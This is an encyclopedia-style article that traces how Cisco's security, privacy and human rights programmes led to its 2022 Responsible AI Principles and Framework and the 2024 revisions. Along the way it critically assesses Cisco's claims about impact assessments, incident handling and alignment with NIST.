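# Cisco's Responsible AI Principles and Framework: origins and development

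## Cisco's privacy, security and human rights programmes up to 2018

Cisco Systems is an American maker of networking, security and collaboration products. In 2022 it published six Responsible AI Principles (transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security and reliability) and a two-page Responsible AI Framework for applying them. Both grew out of Cisco's existing security, privacy and human rights programmes. The security programme gave the company mandatory checks for new products, the privacy programme gave it a form of assessment to copy, and the human rights programme gave it most of its vocabulary for harm to people. Cisco wrote nearly all of the public record on these programmes, so much of what follows relies on the company's own account.

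Cisco reports its product sales under networking, security, collaboration (meeting and messaging tools such as Webex) and observability (software for monitoring how applications and networks perform). Cisco (2026) reported revenue of $17.3 billion for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, up 18% on a year earlier. Much of the current growth comes from equipment for other companies' AI. Narcisi (2026) reported that Cisco projects $9 billion of AI infrastructure revenue for fiscal 2027. The Responsible AI documents mainly concern the AI inside Cisco's own products and the AI tools it buys for internal use. In late 2023, Cisco's chief legal officer wrote that the company had been building predictive AI into its products for over a decade. It used AI to spot anomalies in networks, predict security threats, set statistical baselines in observability software and help with technical support.

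### Security checks and the Trust Center

The security programme goes back to late 2005, when an independent researcher demonstrated the first rootkit for IOS, the operating system on Cisco's network devices. A rootkit is hidden software that keeps an intruder in control of a machine. Cisco recalls in *Trustworthy Systems* that its own analysis found the threat worse than the researcher's work had suggested. The company spent nine months on sweeping changes and gave customers more than 400 hardened versions of IOS. It then extended the effort from IOS to software development in general, and formally launched the Cisco Secure Development Lifecycle (CSDL) in 2008.

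The CSDL is a set of security checks, with privacy checks added later, that products go through from idea to retirement. Its six phases are plan, develop, validate, launch, operate and monitor. Early on, a development team decides which of the more than 200 requirements in the Product Security Baseline apply to its product. These cover areas such as passwords, encryption and logging. The next step is threat modelling, which is set out in Cisco's *Product Security Requirements*. Engineers trace how data flows through the system and mark the boundaries where someone could compromise it. They use a database of known threats to generate a list for that type of product, and they put the most important defences in place first. While they write the code, automated tools search it for common errors such as buffer overflows, and Cisco expects teams to fix the high-priority findings. Before launch,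 testers attack the product with malformed network traffic, open-source hacking tools and web application scanners.

The important year for the later history of AI at Cisco is 2013, when the company made CSDL compliance a "stop-ship-grade requirement" for all new products and development projects, according to its post *Building in Security from the Ground Up* (2014). A team that had not complied could not ship. The same post describes "more products" arriving that met the standard, so coverage was evidently still growing in 2014. Cisco's public security advisories show outsiders which flaws got past the checks, but not which products the checks held back.

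In April 2015 Cisco presented this work to the public through the Trust and Transparency Center, a website now called the Trust Center. The 2015 *Trust and Transparency Center* front page linked to the company's privacy policy, its account of how it built secure products, and a report on law enforcement requests for customer data. It also linked to Cisco's *Trust Principles* (2015), a one-page text dated 17 April 2015 in which the company promised to be trustworthy, transparent and accountable. To be trustworthy, Cisco would protect customers and their data and follow a secure development lifecycle. To be transparent, it would release vulnerability information to everyone at the same time, give prompt notice of breaches and publish figures on government requests. To be accountable, it would help customers verify its claims and admit mistakes that affected their security. The text does not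 mention AI.

Cisco's *Building Trust and Transparency One Step at a Time* (2015) gave some substance to the promise to help customers verify things by announcing a paid service. Customers would be able to examine and test Cisco's hardware and software, including source code, in a secure room at a Cisco site. The first site was in North Carolina, and a select group of customers would try the service first. This is a much stronger check than a published principle, but only for paying customers, and Cisco never announced anything similar for the public.

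The wording of the principles later became softer. The original had "We adhere to a Secure Development Lifecycle". A later, undated version of Cisco's *Trust Principles* states only that the lifecycle "helps our developers build more secure products and services", and it omits the promise of timely breach notices. This omission doesn't show that Cisco stopped notifying anyone, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges companies to report many breaches regardless of their own principles. The later version also lacks the original's version number, date and revision history, so a reader who finds only the newer page cannot tell that a commitment was removed.

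### Privacy assessments and what they produce

Michelle Dennedy joined Cisco as its first chief privacy officer in September 2015. Dennedy had held the same post at Intel Security and Sun Microsystems and had co-written *The Privacy Engineer's Manifesto*, a 2014 book that treats privacy as part of the product life cycle. In its welcome post, Cisco said Dennedy would help shape product development as well as policy. The company also dates its dedicated privacy team to 2015. The team worked on privacy by design, which means building privacy protections into a product from the start.

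The team's main tool is the privacy impact assessment (PIA), a review of how a product or internal system handles personal data. Cisco's *Our View on GDPR* describes the method. While a product is still a concept, engineers scope the project against privacy principles. They then map where the data is, who uses it, and how and where Cisco processes it. Next, assessors pair each type of data with its state (at rest, in motion or in use), because a stored billing record and a password crossing a network are exposed in different ways. For each pairing, they look for weaknesses in policy, internal processes, technology and outside factors such as suppliers or regulation. Engineers build in controls to address these weaknesses, then verify the controls and update the company's data inventory before release. If the data or its use changes materially, the product goes through the process again.

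According to the chief legal officer's 2023 account, Cisco will not approve a product for launch, or an application for use in its own IT systems, until it has gone through a PIA. Cisco has not said which findings would block a product that has completed one. The date of the rule is also a little uncertain. In its fiscal 2019 social responsibility report, Cisco called the PIA "now a mandatory step prior to product release", which suggests a fairly recent change, several years after the team began work.

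After a product PIA, Cisco turns the information into plain language and publishes it in the Trust Center as a Privacy Data Sheet. Cisco's (2022) sheet for Cognitive Intelligence, a cloud service that uses machine learning to detect malware, is a fair example. Its tables list the personal data involved, the purpose of each kind, who has access, how long Cisco keeps it and which subcontractors handle it. One of the service's inputs is Encrypted Traffic Analytics, a Cisco technology that looks for malware in encrypted traffic without decrypting it. Cisco discloses in the footnotes that the first packet of a connection, which the service collects, can contain cookies, usernames and passwords if the connection is not encrypted. Cisco usually keeps data for 90 days but may keep source data from suspected or confirmed infections indefinitely for research.

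A customer can therefore check a good deal about the data, but the PIA itself stays inside the company. The sheet has no entry for how often the machine learning makes mistakes or whether those mistakes affect some people more than others. European data protection authorities have approved Cisco's corporate rules for handling EU personal data as a controller, which is outside confirmation of the policies but not of any particular assessment. Privacy reviews of this kind were not meant to catch discrimination, and Cisco's vocabulary for discrimination came from its human rights programme.

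### The human rights policy and the 2018 statements

Allegations about Cisco's business in China came before its human rights policy. Documents leaked in 2008 showed that Cisco saw the "Golden Shield", China's internet censorship effort, as a sales opportunity (Sherman, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, 2026). In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, alleged that Cisco had developed customised software that the Chinese authorities used to identify, arrest and torture practitioners. David Scheffer, a former US war crimes ambassador who supported the plaintiffs in a court brief, summarises the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). The Supreme Court ended the suit on 23 June 2026, holding that American courts were the wrong forum for such claims, so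 the ruling does not settle what Cisco did.

Also in 2011, the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, developed by John Ruggie. Under the principles, a company should adopt a human rights policy, assess and reduce the risks it creates, and provide ways for people to report harm and obtain a remedy. Cisco committed to develop a plan for applying them during fiscal 2012, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cisco Issues 2011 Corporate Social Responsibility Report*. The company's next annual report included both the policy and the plan. In *Commemorating UN Human Rights Day*, Pond (2012), a Cisco executive vice president, wrote that the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility had helped and that the plan covered governance, training and regular review. Cisco later attributed the policy to its move from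 networking hardware towards software and cloud services, and did not mention the lawsuit. Nothing in the record links the policy to the lawsuit, although the timing raises the possibility.

Cisco updates its human rights policy every year. The *Global Human Rights Policy* (2024) commits the company to all internationally recognised human rights and to helping with remedies where it has caused or contributed to harm. Where its products are only linked to the harm, Cisco promises to use its "leverage". The policy's list of main issues mentions AI once, as one of several examples under privacy.

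Cisco first addressed AI in detail in 2018, when it published human rights position statements on encryption, data localisation, government surveillance, the internet of things, big data and AI (Cisco, 2018). The AI statement discusses five rights.

- **Non-discrimination.** AI could remove human bias from decisions, but biased data or algorithms could also disadvantage people because of their race, sex, language or religion. Cisco's examples are court sentencing, access to credit, the shortlisting of job candidates and the identification of potential terrorists.
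- **Privacy.** The concern is AI in surveillance and law enforcement. Cisco adds that a loss of privacy can lead to further violations, of liberty, free opinion or peaceful assembly.
- **Freedom of expression.** AI can help companies deal with hate speech and terrorist content at scale. The same tools put expression at risk, above all when they check social media posts against a platform's terms of service.
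- **Children's rights.** Voice recognition, smart assistants, smart toys and educational systems can all benefit children, provided that safeguards protect their privacy and well-being.
- **Labour rights.** Automation could push workers, particularly low-skilled ones, into unemployment or precarious work unless they get retraining.

This account of the risks holds up well, but the section on Cisco's own AI is thinner. It gives four examples: Encrypted Traffic Analytics; MindMeld, an acquired company whose technology made Webex interfaces more conversational; first place for a team from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, in a contest to detect fake news; and a study with Oxford Economics of how technology would change jobs. Cisco does not describe testing its own AI products against the five rights in any of these examples. The examples under discrimination, which are sentencing, credit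 and hiring, are uses of AI by others.

The commitments mostly concern future work or support for others. Cisco "will raise awareness" of human rights among its engineers, for instance by identifying higher-risk uses of AI, and will support academic programmes that teach ethics to technical professions. It supports dialogue between engineers, lawyers and human rights experts, and helps suppliers to retrain workers. One sentence covers work already under way, "active projects to identify bad actors and negative uses" of AI, but gives no details. The encryption statement in the same document is much firmer. In it, Cisco says that it does not deliberately build backdoors into its products, and cites the Product Security Baseline and the CSDL as its means of keeping them secure.

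A closing section on all six subjects introduces "human rights by design", Cisco's term for assessing a product's possible effects on human rights while designing it. Cisco says it is "committed to taking" this approach to AI and to reviewing the long-term effects of existing products. The only concrete step it names is, again, raising awareness among engineers. It also concedes that "not every sale that is legal should be made" and promises to develop its ethical framework further.

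### Did Cisco build human rights into AI design in 2018?

Cisco now makes a stronger claim about that year. It writes in *Human Rights Due Diligence*, an undated page on its current practice, that "in 2018, we incorporated security, privacy, and human rights principles into AI design", and that it used the existing CSDL to do so.

The security part is believable, because every new product had to comply with the CSDL from 2013, and that would have included AI products. The privacy part is also plausible, since the PIA was mandatory by fiscal 2019. The human rights part is more doubtful. The 2018 document mentions the CSDL only under encryption, not in connection with AI. In the post announcing the statements, Cisco listed assessing new products for human rights risks among its priorities "moving forward". A year later, in its fiscal 2019 report, the company still described turning the statements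 into guidelines for product development and sales as its "next goal".

Building human rights into product design was still only a plan in December 2020. That month, Cisco's chief legal officer, Mark Chandler, described a human rights review of three business units (collaboration, security and the internet of things). He wrote that the company now intended to examine its product design requirements to make sure they included human rights and fairness principles "from the very beginning" (Cisco, 2020). Cisco also added protection against discrimination to the main issues in its human rights policy that month, two years after the AI statement had put it first.

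The mismatch probably arose because the later claim reuses a control from Cisco's *The Responsible AI Framework*, first published in 2022. The control reads "Incorporate security, privacy, and human rights principles into AI design", again through the CSDL. The later claim is worded almost identically, but in the past tense and dated 2018. In the chief legal officer's more modest 2023 account, Cisco "published our commitment" in 2018 and formalised it in 2022. Engineers may have done work in 2018 that the company never made public, but unless Cisco releases a design requirement from that year that mentions human rights, it appears only to have made a commitment in 2018.

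## From internal AI rules to published principles, 2019 to 2022

Cisco set up a central Business and Human Rights team in fiscal 2019, which began in late July 2018. According to Cisco's report for fiscal 2020, the team looked for human rights risks across the company, advised managers on preventing them and trained employees who might encounter them. A deputy general counsel led the team and reported to the chief legal officer.

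This team used a method called saliency mapping to carry out the review of three business units that Chandler described in December 2020. A company's salient human rights issues are the ones where its business could do people the most severe harm. The mapping involved reviewing planned products, interviewing Cisco leaders and talking to outside experts. Cisco says the consultancy Article One mapped the collaboration and security units. Article One brought outside expertise but was not an independent auditor, because Cisco belonged to its Business Roundtable on Human Rights and AI.

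In its summary of the mapping, Cisco (2020) said that its technology generally advanced human rights, and that where it could do harm, the harm came "primarily from applications of use by governments". It also said that it had far less control over a product after selling it. In response to the mapping, the company formed a Human Rights Advisory Committee under the chief legal officer. According to Cisco's 2021 Purpose Report, its annual report on social and environmental matters, this committee recommended a framework for assessing the misuse of Cisco products, with the work planned for fiscal 2022.

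The AI rules came from a parallel effort that began in 2019, the AI/ML (machine learning) Trust Strategy. Staff from engineering, security, privacy and human rights were to write internal standards, including "fairness" requirements to prevent unintended bias and give people with disabilities access. Cisco planned to review the CSDL in fiscal 2021 to adapt it to AI, then test the new requirements in pilots. That timetable is further evidence against Cisco's later claim that it had used the CSDL in 2018 to build human rights principles into AI design.

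### Training data at Webex

Cisco traces the framework partly to a fault in Webex. Virtual backgrounds hide the room behind a person in a video meeting, so the software has to separate the person from the surroundings. Early research versions did this badly for some hair textures and styles, and in some lighting, sometimes removing part of the person's appearance. *Valuing Privacy and Inclusion in Software Design* (Faucett, 2023) reprints Cisco's account of the repair. Engineers decided they needed training images that better represented Webex users, collected them from sources such as open data and consenting contributors, and fixed the problem before release. Cisco writes that it "built on the learnings from the Webex team" when it launched the framework in 2022. The account gives no error rates from before or after the repair.

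An outside press report shows the same concern at Webex before the launch. Cyprus Mail's *Skin in the game* (2021) describes a January 2021 feature that recognises a thumbs-up gesture. It reports, without testing the feature, that Cisco worked to ensure skin tone would not affect it.

Chris Rowen, a Cisco vice president of engineering, explains in *Designing responsible AI systems* how an engineer might turn this concern into a procedure. He wanted explicit checkpoints at which developers and others would examine the work, and possibly tests that a system must pass before deployment. Developers would first write down who would use the system. For a speech system, they might set target percentages for different accents, ages, voice pitches and room echoes. They would build the training data to match, then test for a wider range of characteristics than they had trained for, since this might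 reveal unexpected weaknesses.

Rowen also asked developers to consider the consequences of small errors. If speech enhancement in a video meeting made the average woman 2% quieter than her male colleagues, the difference could reduce women's influence at work over many meetings, even though nobody had denied them a loan or a job.

### The framework before its launch

Cisco described a responsible AI framework in corporate reports for some months before it announced one to the public. Cisco's 2021 Purpose Report, which covers the fiscal year to July 2021, has a section on a "Responsible AI/ML Framework". Every product or service containing AI had to meet design requirements on privacy, security and unintended bias. Cisco wrote the requirements with the engineers who would have to follow them, and used their comments to keep the rules practical. When customers, partners or employees reported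 unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions, an incident response team would analyse the reports.

The report describes the Responsible AI/ML Committee in the future tense, as a body that "will" set policy, advise leaders, review incident reports and take on sensitive or high-risk cases "that cannot be effectively mitigated". On 13 January 2022, Cisco told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it had established the committee. The office had asked companies about biometric technologies, which identify people or infer things about them from their faces, voices or other bodily features.

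In that filing, Cisco (2022) gives the fullest account of how the internal rules worked. The baseline requirements covered how a model was defined and documented, the quality and licensing of its data, bias, user consent, monitoring and protection from attack. A model directly involved in decisions with a possible legal or human rights impact also needed an in-depth assessment before it reached the market. Cisco called this "a gating function" that would stop deployment until the potential for harm "is minimized". This commitment is stronger than anything in the principles or framework Cisco published for customers in 2022, where it promises to assess such models but not to hold any back. Cisco does not specify in the filing how low the potential for harm had to be to count as minimised.

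The filing also gives the example of Webex, which used facial recognition to put names on people in meetings, but only if both the customer organisation and the individual had opted in. At enrolment, the software turned several views of a face, such as with and without glasses, into a string of numbers, which it later compared with faces in meetings. Cisco argued that using several views made matching more accurate and reduced bias. It also told the White House that it had "rigorously tested" the models for accuracy and bias, but did not include the results.

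Cisco's Meraki security cameras detected people and vehicles but did not identify anyone. Cisco wrote that customers "consistently request" identification, but that it refused because misuse was likely and accurate identification in public spaces was very difficult. It acknowledged giving up possible revenue. This is the most concrete act of restraint in Cisco's early AI record, and customers can check it from the cameras' features. It is weaker evidence that the framework worked, because Cisco does not credit the decision to the committee or to an assessment, and its caution about facial recognition predates the launch. Soon after the European Commission proposed its AI rules in April 2021, Cisco's Matt Houlihan wrote that the company would use the technology only with people's explicit prior consent.

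### The public launch in early 2022

Anurag Dhingra, a Cisco executive, announced the "Responsible AI initiative" in a post called *Transparency Is Key*. The exact day is uncertain, but it was no later than 9 March 2022, when Alissa Cooper, Cisco's chief technology officer for technology policy, wrote in a policy post that the company had "recently announced" the framework (Cisco, 2022). The launch probably came after 13 January, since the White House filing of that day still uses the older AI/ML name and mentions no published principles.

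Cisco's launch post gives two reasons why AI needed its own rules. Incomplete or inconsistent training data can make models biased, and some models reach their results through machine-generated processes that are hard for people to understand. Dhingra wrote that Cisco had added development guidelines, testing and response procedures to the CSDL, and would use the Trust Center to hear from customers about AI.

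According to Cooper's post, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the United States, China and Britain were working on rules or guidance. Cisco supported stricter duties for riskier systems. It also wanted lawmakers to recognise a "vast category" of low-risk AI, such as software that manages network traffic or detects security threats. Cisco sells that kind of software, so it had a commercial interest in how lawmakers classified risk.

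On 18 August 2022 Dhingra published a second post, *Our Responsible Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, to introduce a Gartner research report on bias and explainable AI. The post lists the framework's five areas and describes the second as "Lightweight Controls" within the CSDL. It now describes the incident response team as "a small team". Cisco does not explain "lightweight", but the word fits its earlier wish to keep requirements practical for engineers. It need not contradict the White House filing, because Cisco could apply a light baseline to every product and a demanding assessment to a few. The August post does not mention the demanding assessment.

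### The six principles

*Cisco Principles for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a general statement for each principle, followed in italics by what Cisco calls a concrete working practice. The practice is not always a firmer commitment than the general statement.

Cisco's general statement and its working practice differ most clearly on transparency. In the general statement, Cisco promises that "we inform customers" when AI takes part in decisions that seriously affect them. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can then object. The working practice covers more information, but only sets a "goal" of telling users when a product contains AI, what the AI is for, what class of model it is, which demographic groups the data represents and which controls apply. Cisco's customers are mostly organisations, so an employee who uses Webex because an employer bought it is a user, covered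 mainly by the goal rather than the promise.

On **fairness**, Cisco recognises that AI can amplify human bias but can also help people find it. It writes that better decisions require "assurance" that the training data represents everyone to whom the AI will be applied. In practice, it "strives to identify and remediate" harmful bias only in algorithms, data and applications directly involved in consequential decisions, which it defines as those that could have a legal or human rights impact on individuals or groups. It has also set up ways for customers to send concerns to the incident response team.

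The **accountability** principle covers unintended as well as intended uses. Companies "must take responsibility" for their AI through controls that keep it working as planned and help prevent inappropriate use. The framework requires Cisco's teams to consider privacy, security and human rights from the start of development to the end of a system's life. They must document how they use AI, and the company conducts impact assessments overseen by leaders from several departments. Staff owe these binding duties to Cisco, which does not promise to publish the documentation or the assessments.

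The general rule for privacy applies when AI uses personal data or makes decisions for or about a person. Designers must build in controls to keep the use of data permitted, fit for its purpose, proportionate and fair. Cisco must maintain those controls throughout the life of the data and the product. The practice consists of the CSDL's existing privacy engineering and a commitment to follow Cisco's global privacy policy, so little of the privacy principle is specific to AI.

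Cisco's **security** statement calls for sharing information about vulnerabilities and attacks, and for testing against both conventional attacks and adversarial machine learning, in which an attacker manipulates a model's inputs or training data to make it fail. It says the company "has added specific security controls for AI" covering resistance to attack, data protection, privacy, threat modelling, monitoring and suppliers' compliance. Cisco (2024) refers more loosely to applying controls from its "existing expertise".

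**Reliability** means that a system consistently produces the desired output, given the data it learned from. Cisco writes that companies can achieve accuracy only through systematic testing for reproducible results. It designs and tests for reliability, and its responsible AI assessment checks for controls that keep a system consistent with its purpose in varying conditions. Where Cisco finds a possible effect on safety, it says "we impose additional integrity controls". This statement is also binding, although Cisco sets no accuracy target and does not describe the extra controls.

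### The five areas of the framework

The two-page framework assigns the work of carrying out these principles. Its first area, guidance and oversight, creates the Responsible AI Committee, whose members are senior executives from Cisco's business units and from departments including legal, sales, government affairs, human rights, privacy, security and human resources. The January filing did not mention human resources. The committee advises the company, oversees adoption of the framework, and reviews incident reports and any sensitive or high-risk uses of AI that business units propose. Cisco does not name the members, expressly give them the power to refuse a proposal, or say whether anyone from outside the company can join.

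Cisco's controls include security, privacy and human rights processes for AI within the CSDL. The company assesses models and data directly involved in decisions that could have an adverse legal or human rights impact. It also applies measures against unintended bias, monitors models, and works on fairness and transparency. In December 2022, its chief legal officer, Dev Stahlkopf, connected these steps more explicitly, telling Cisco's newsroom that design controls in the development process "trigger Responsible AI Impact Assessments". In its Purpose Report that month, Cisco assigned these assessments of new technologies to a Responsible AI Working Group. Cisco did not report how many assessments it had completed or what they had changed.

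The third area, incident management, extends Cisco's system for security and privacy incidents to reports of bias and discrimination. The Responsible AI Incident Response Team analyses each report and brings in whichever team can resolve it. Cisco then tracks the incident and reports it to a "governance board", presumably the committee. The framework is firmer than the earlier texts about replying to the person who complained. The 2021 Purpose Report and the White House filing say Cisco "may report back" to that person, while the framework says it "reports findings and remediation steps to the original submitter or a broader group". The "or" still allows Cisco to inform others without informing the person who complained.

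Cisco's *Defining Artificial Intelligence Security Vulnerabilities* (2024) directs people who find discriminatory behaviour in a product to the company's general ethics webform or email address, while security flaws go to its product security team. The framework contains no promise of public notices for bias like Cisco's security advisories.

The last two areas, industry leadership and external engagement, concern Cisco's role outside the company. Industry leadership means making responsible AI a focus when Cisco develops new technology, and working in forums such as the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, EqualAI and Article One's roundtable. External engagement includes talking to governments, sponsoring research on ethics and AI, and work that, in Cisco's words, "monitors, tracks, and influences" legislation. Some of this is easy to verify, since the White House filing is a public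 example. Cisco (2022) wrote in October that its research group had treated responsible AI as an important direction for about two years, so this research also began before the launch.

### The focus on bias and consequential decisions

Under its title, the framework limits the three "by design" methods to "personal data and consequential decisions", and the only kinds of AI incident it names are bias and discrimination. This focus suits systems that rank job applicants or identify faces better than it suits much of Cisco's own business. For example, a security product that wrongly cut off a hospital's network could hurt patients without making a decision about any particular person. The reliability principle and its extra safety controls would apply, but it is unclear whether the fault would count as a consequential decision and lead to the in-depth assessment.

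Rowen's example of the quieter voice is also a borderline case under the definition. The harm is real but gradual, and no single volume adjustment has an obvious legal effect. Cisco could treat the pattern as discrimination, and therefore as a human rights impact, but the published definition does not require it to. Meeting software is more likely to cause this kind of gradual unfairness than the kind involved in a refused loan.

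The framework deals mostly with how Cisco builds its models and less with misuse by buyers, although the main danger identified in the 2020 mapping was what governments did with Cisco's technology. The accountability principle mentions inappropriate use, but the framework has no process for deciding whether to sell an AI product to a particular customer. Cisco left part of the work on misuse to its human rights team, which, according to Stahlkopf, assessed how people could misuse products and worked with engineers on protections. The framework also doesn't name three subjects from the 2018 AI statement (workers' jobs, freedom of expression and children's rights), although the general commitment to human rights would cover them.

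The framework also mainly covers models that Cisco makes. It describes controls for "model creation and the selection of training data", whereas Cisco's 2024 version expressly covers building on third-party AI. Neither 2022 text mentions generative AI. The reliability principle depends on testers being able to define a desired output and check that the system reproduces it, which is much harder when a system can write a different answer each time.

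## Generative AI and the revised documents, 2023 to 2024

On 25 October 2023 Cisco announced an AI assistant for Webex that would summarise meetings, suggest replies to call-centre staff and soften the tone of blunt messages. These tasks use generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. Cisco (2023) planned to combine commercial, open-source, in-house and customer-supplied language models. It assured customers that the assistant's capabilities "align with Cisco's Responsible AI Framework". The published framework was probably still the 2022 text, which deals mainly with models that Cisco creates, so customers could not learn from it how Cisco would examine another firm's model.

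### The AI Impact Assessment

Nine days later, Cisco's chief legal officer, Dev Stahlkopf, described the review meant to do this, which Cisco called the Responsible AI assessment at the time. Cisco used it when its engineers were developing an AI-powered product or feature, and when the company hired an outside vendor to provide AI tools or services for its own operations.

Trained assessors gather information from the team that submits a proposal. They examine the model, its training data, any fine-tuning (further training for a narrower task), the prompts (instructions given to the model), privacy practices and testing methods. They consider both intended and unintended uses, and try to reduce any risk to the six principles. Specialists from several Cisco departments designed the process, which is based on the privacy impact assessment. In a later post on the EU AI Pact, a voluntary pledge,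 Cisco added third-party technologies and vendors to the list of what assessors examine.

In that post Cisco dates the assessment to 2023, "as the use of generative AI became more prolific", but some form of it existed earlier. The 2022 principles mention a "responsible AI assessment", and in January 2022 Cisco told the White House about in-depth reviews of consequential models. Cisco probably widened an existing review in 2023 and adapted it to generative AI. The assessment changed little in substance when it took its present name. A near-identical Cisco article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, has "AI impact assessment" where the November post has "RAI assessment".

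Cisco was less definite about enforcement. In the November post it wrote that no product could launch without a PIA, but it did not say the same of the AI assessment. Cisco's *FY25 Purpose Report* (2025) is clearer about timing, saying that the company performs the assessment before it "provides, integrates, or deploys AI". That wording also covers AI tools that Cisco builds for its own staff, which neither of the 2023 triggers clearly covered. The report still does not say that a bad result would stop a launch. The "gating function" in Cisco's White House filing remains its clearest promise of that kind.

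Cisco's *FY24 Purpose Report* (2024) gives a total of more than 275 assessments for fiscal 2024, or about five a week. Cisco does not say how many were of products and how many were of purchased tools, or how many led to a change or a refusal. Outsiders cannot check the total. The yearly outside review that Cisco (2024) describes in its sustainability reporting index covers only selected data on greenhouse gases, water and waste.

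The same year, Cisco carried out a separate human rights assessment of data enrichment workers, who label and refine data for AI. Cisco identified low wages, excessive hours and mental stress among the risks these workers may face. Its published descriptions of the AI Impact Assessment mention training data, but not the working conditions of the people who prepare it.

### An illustration: a meeting summariser

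In this invented example, Webex engineers want to turn meeting transcripts into short lists of decisions and tasks, using a language model from another company. The problems that assessors find are also invented, but the steps come from Cisco's documents. Cisco has built real features in a similar way. According to its *Webex Connect Text Summarization AI Transparency Note*, Webex Connect summarised customer-service conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, through a Microsoft cloud service.

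The engineers developing an AI feature submit it for assessment. It is meant to help people catch up on a meeting they missed. An assessor asks how else customers might use it. A manager could count the tasks beside each name to rate employees, or an employer could use a summary as evidence in a disciplinary hearing. If the model attributed a remark to the wrong person, the error could affect somebody's job.

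The assessor next examines the model and its training data. Cisco did not train this model and may have little information about it beyond the supplier's documentation, so the assessor relies more on tests of its output. These might show that the summaries leave out people with certain accents because the software transcribed their speech incorrectly. Cisco's *AI Transparency Technical Notes*, a set of questions and answers for Webex customers, confirms that the company's assessments cover training datasets, model behaviour and the fairness of outputs.

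The assessor asks whether the engineers fine-tuned the model and, if so, on whose meetings. By default, Webex trains models on off-the-shelf datasets, Cisco's internal data or synthetic data, not on customers' content. The prompt also needs review, because an instruction to list the decisions from every meeting could lead the model to invent one when the participants made none.

The feature also goes through a PIA, because transcripts contain personal data and Cisco would send them to the supplier's service. Cisco writes in *AI Development, Data Privacy, Security, and Safety* that, for features that run on Microsoft's service, it does not keep customers' input after the model has processed it, and Microsoft does not store the data. Cisco also passes on Microsoft's assurance that Microsoft does not use the content to improve its models.

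The engineers might respond by labelling the summaries as AI-generated and linking each task to the relevant part of the transcript. If Cisco judged the feature to be higher risk, its 2024 principles would require extra testing and controls, and the business unit could take the proposal to the Responsible AI Committee. After launch, customers could read a technical note about the model, but not the assessment.

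The supplier might later replace the model with a new version. A product goes through another PIA when its use of personal data changes materially, but Cisco does not say whether a new version of an outside model requires another AI Impact Assessment. This matters for the summariser because a new version could lead it to make different mistakes, even if Cisco's own code stays the same.

### Does the framework align with NIST's?

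Stahlkopf also wrote in November 2023 that Cisco's framework "aligns to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its framework in January 2023, about a year after Cisco published its own, so Cisco cannot have based the 2022 text on the finished NIST document. Cisco repeats the claim in the IAPP article and in *What is responsible AI?*, a page on its website, but it does not match its clauses to NIST's in any of these places.

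At the launch, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said that the framework would help organisations with AI principles "convert those principles into practice", according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Cisco was one such organisation. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies, responsibilities and training, and build a culture of managing risk. This function runs through the other three.
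- **Map:** establish what a system is for, whom it could affect and which parts come from outside suppliers, then make a first decision on whether to go ahead.
- **Measure:** test the system before release and regularly while it is in use, and document the results.
- **Manage:** rank the risks, decide how to treat them, and prepare for incidents and recovery.

Cisco comes closest to NIST's framework on governance. Its committee of senior executives fits NIST's expectation that leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and the company trains its assessors. NIST also expects an inventory of AI systems and a documented risk tolerance. Cisco requires teams to document their AI use cases, which could supply an inventory, but it has not published a risk tolerance.

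The 2022 framework includes little of NIST's mapping function beyond a review of consequential models. The 2023 assessment matches that function much better because it covers unintended uses and outside suppliers. Cisco wrote that it had already adapted the assessment to "emerging standards", so NIST's work may have influenced this part of the programme.

The biggest gap is in measurement. NIST expects organisations to document their test sets and metrics, monitor systems in use, and record results on fairness, safety and the environmental impact of training. Cisco's 2022 framework lists bias mitigation and model monitoring among its controls but sets no metrics for either. NIST also wants regular reviews to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. Cisco's assessors may well qualify as such experts, but the company does not say how independent they are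 of the product teams.

Cisco's incident management corresponds to part of the manage function. NIST also expects a way to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, a way for users to appeal, and a record of the risks that remain for buyers and users. Cisco's framework does not provide for any of these. Its last two areas, industry leadership and external engagement, have no close counterpart among NIST's functions. They mostly concern forums, research and legislation, whereas NIST asks for feedback from people outside the development team, including affected communities.

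Cisco's claim to align with NIST's framework is true only in a loose sense. The framework is voluntary, its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and organisations may choose which categories to apply, so a company can claim alignment without doing everything in it. Cisco's programme has a similar general structure, but customers cannot tell from the claim how thoroughly Cisco measures its systems. NIST is revising the 2023 version of the framework.

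### The revised framework

Cisco revised both documents, most likely in the first months of 2024. Copies of the 2022 texts on the website of CDW, a technology reseller, are labelled "fy24q1". If this refers to the first quarter of Cisco's fiscal 2024, the old texts were still circulating between 30 July and late October 2023. The label could also follow CDW's calendar, which would make it January to March 2024. InnoLead's *Cisco Responsible AI Framework & Principles* (2024), a page dated 10 April, offers both documents for download, and its copy of the principles has a 2024 copyright notice. InnoLead's description of the framework echoes the revised wording, so Cisco had probably updated that document by April too.

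Neither revised text has an exact date, a version number or a list of changes. The main differences between Cisco's 2022 framework and its 2024 replacement are as follows.

| Subject | 2022 | 2024 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Model creation and training data, for products, services and internal operations | Adds building on third-party models and expressly covers internal AI tools | Wider |
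| Assessments | Models and data directly involved in decisions with possible legal or human rights harm | "Relevant" AI uses, models and functions | Wider |
| Specific controls | Bias mitigation, model monitoring, fairness and transparency | No equivalent list | Looser |
| Incidents | Bias and discrimination | AI incidents of any kind | Wider |
| Incident handling | Responsible AI Incident Response Team, with reports to a governance board | AI Governance Team, with no mention of a board | Looser on reporting |
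| Industry forums | Three named organisations | Open-source and standards bodies, without names | Looser |
| Outside partners | Research institutions | Adds industry associations and civil society organisations | Wider |

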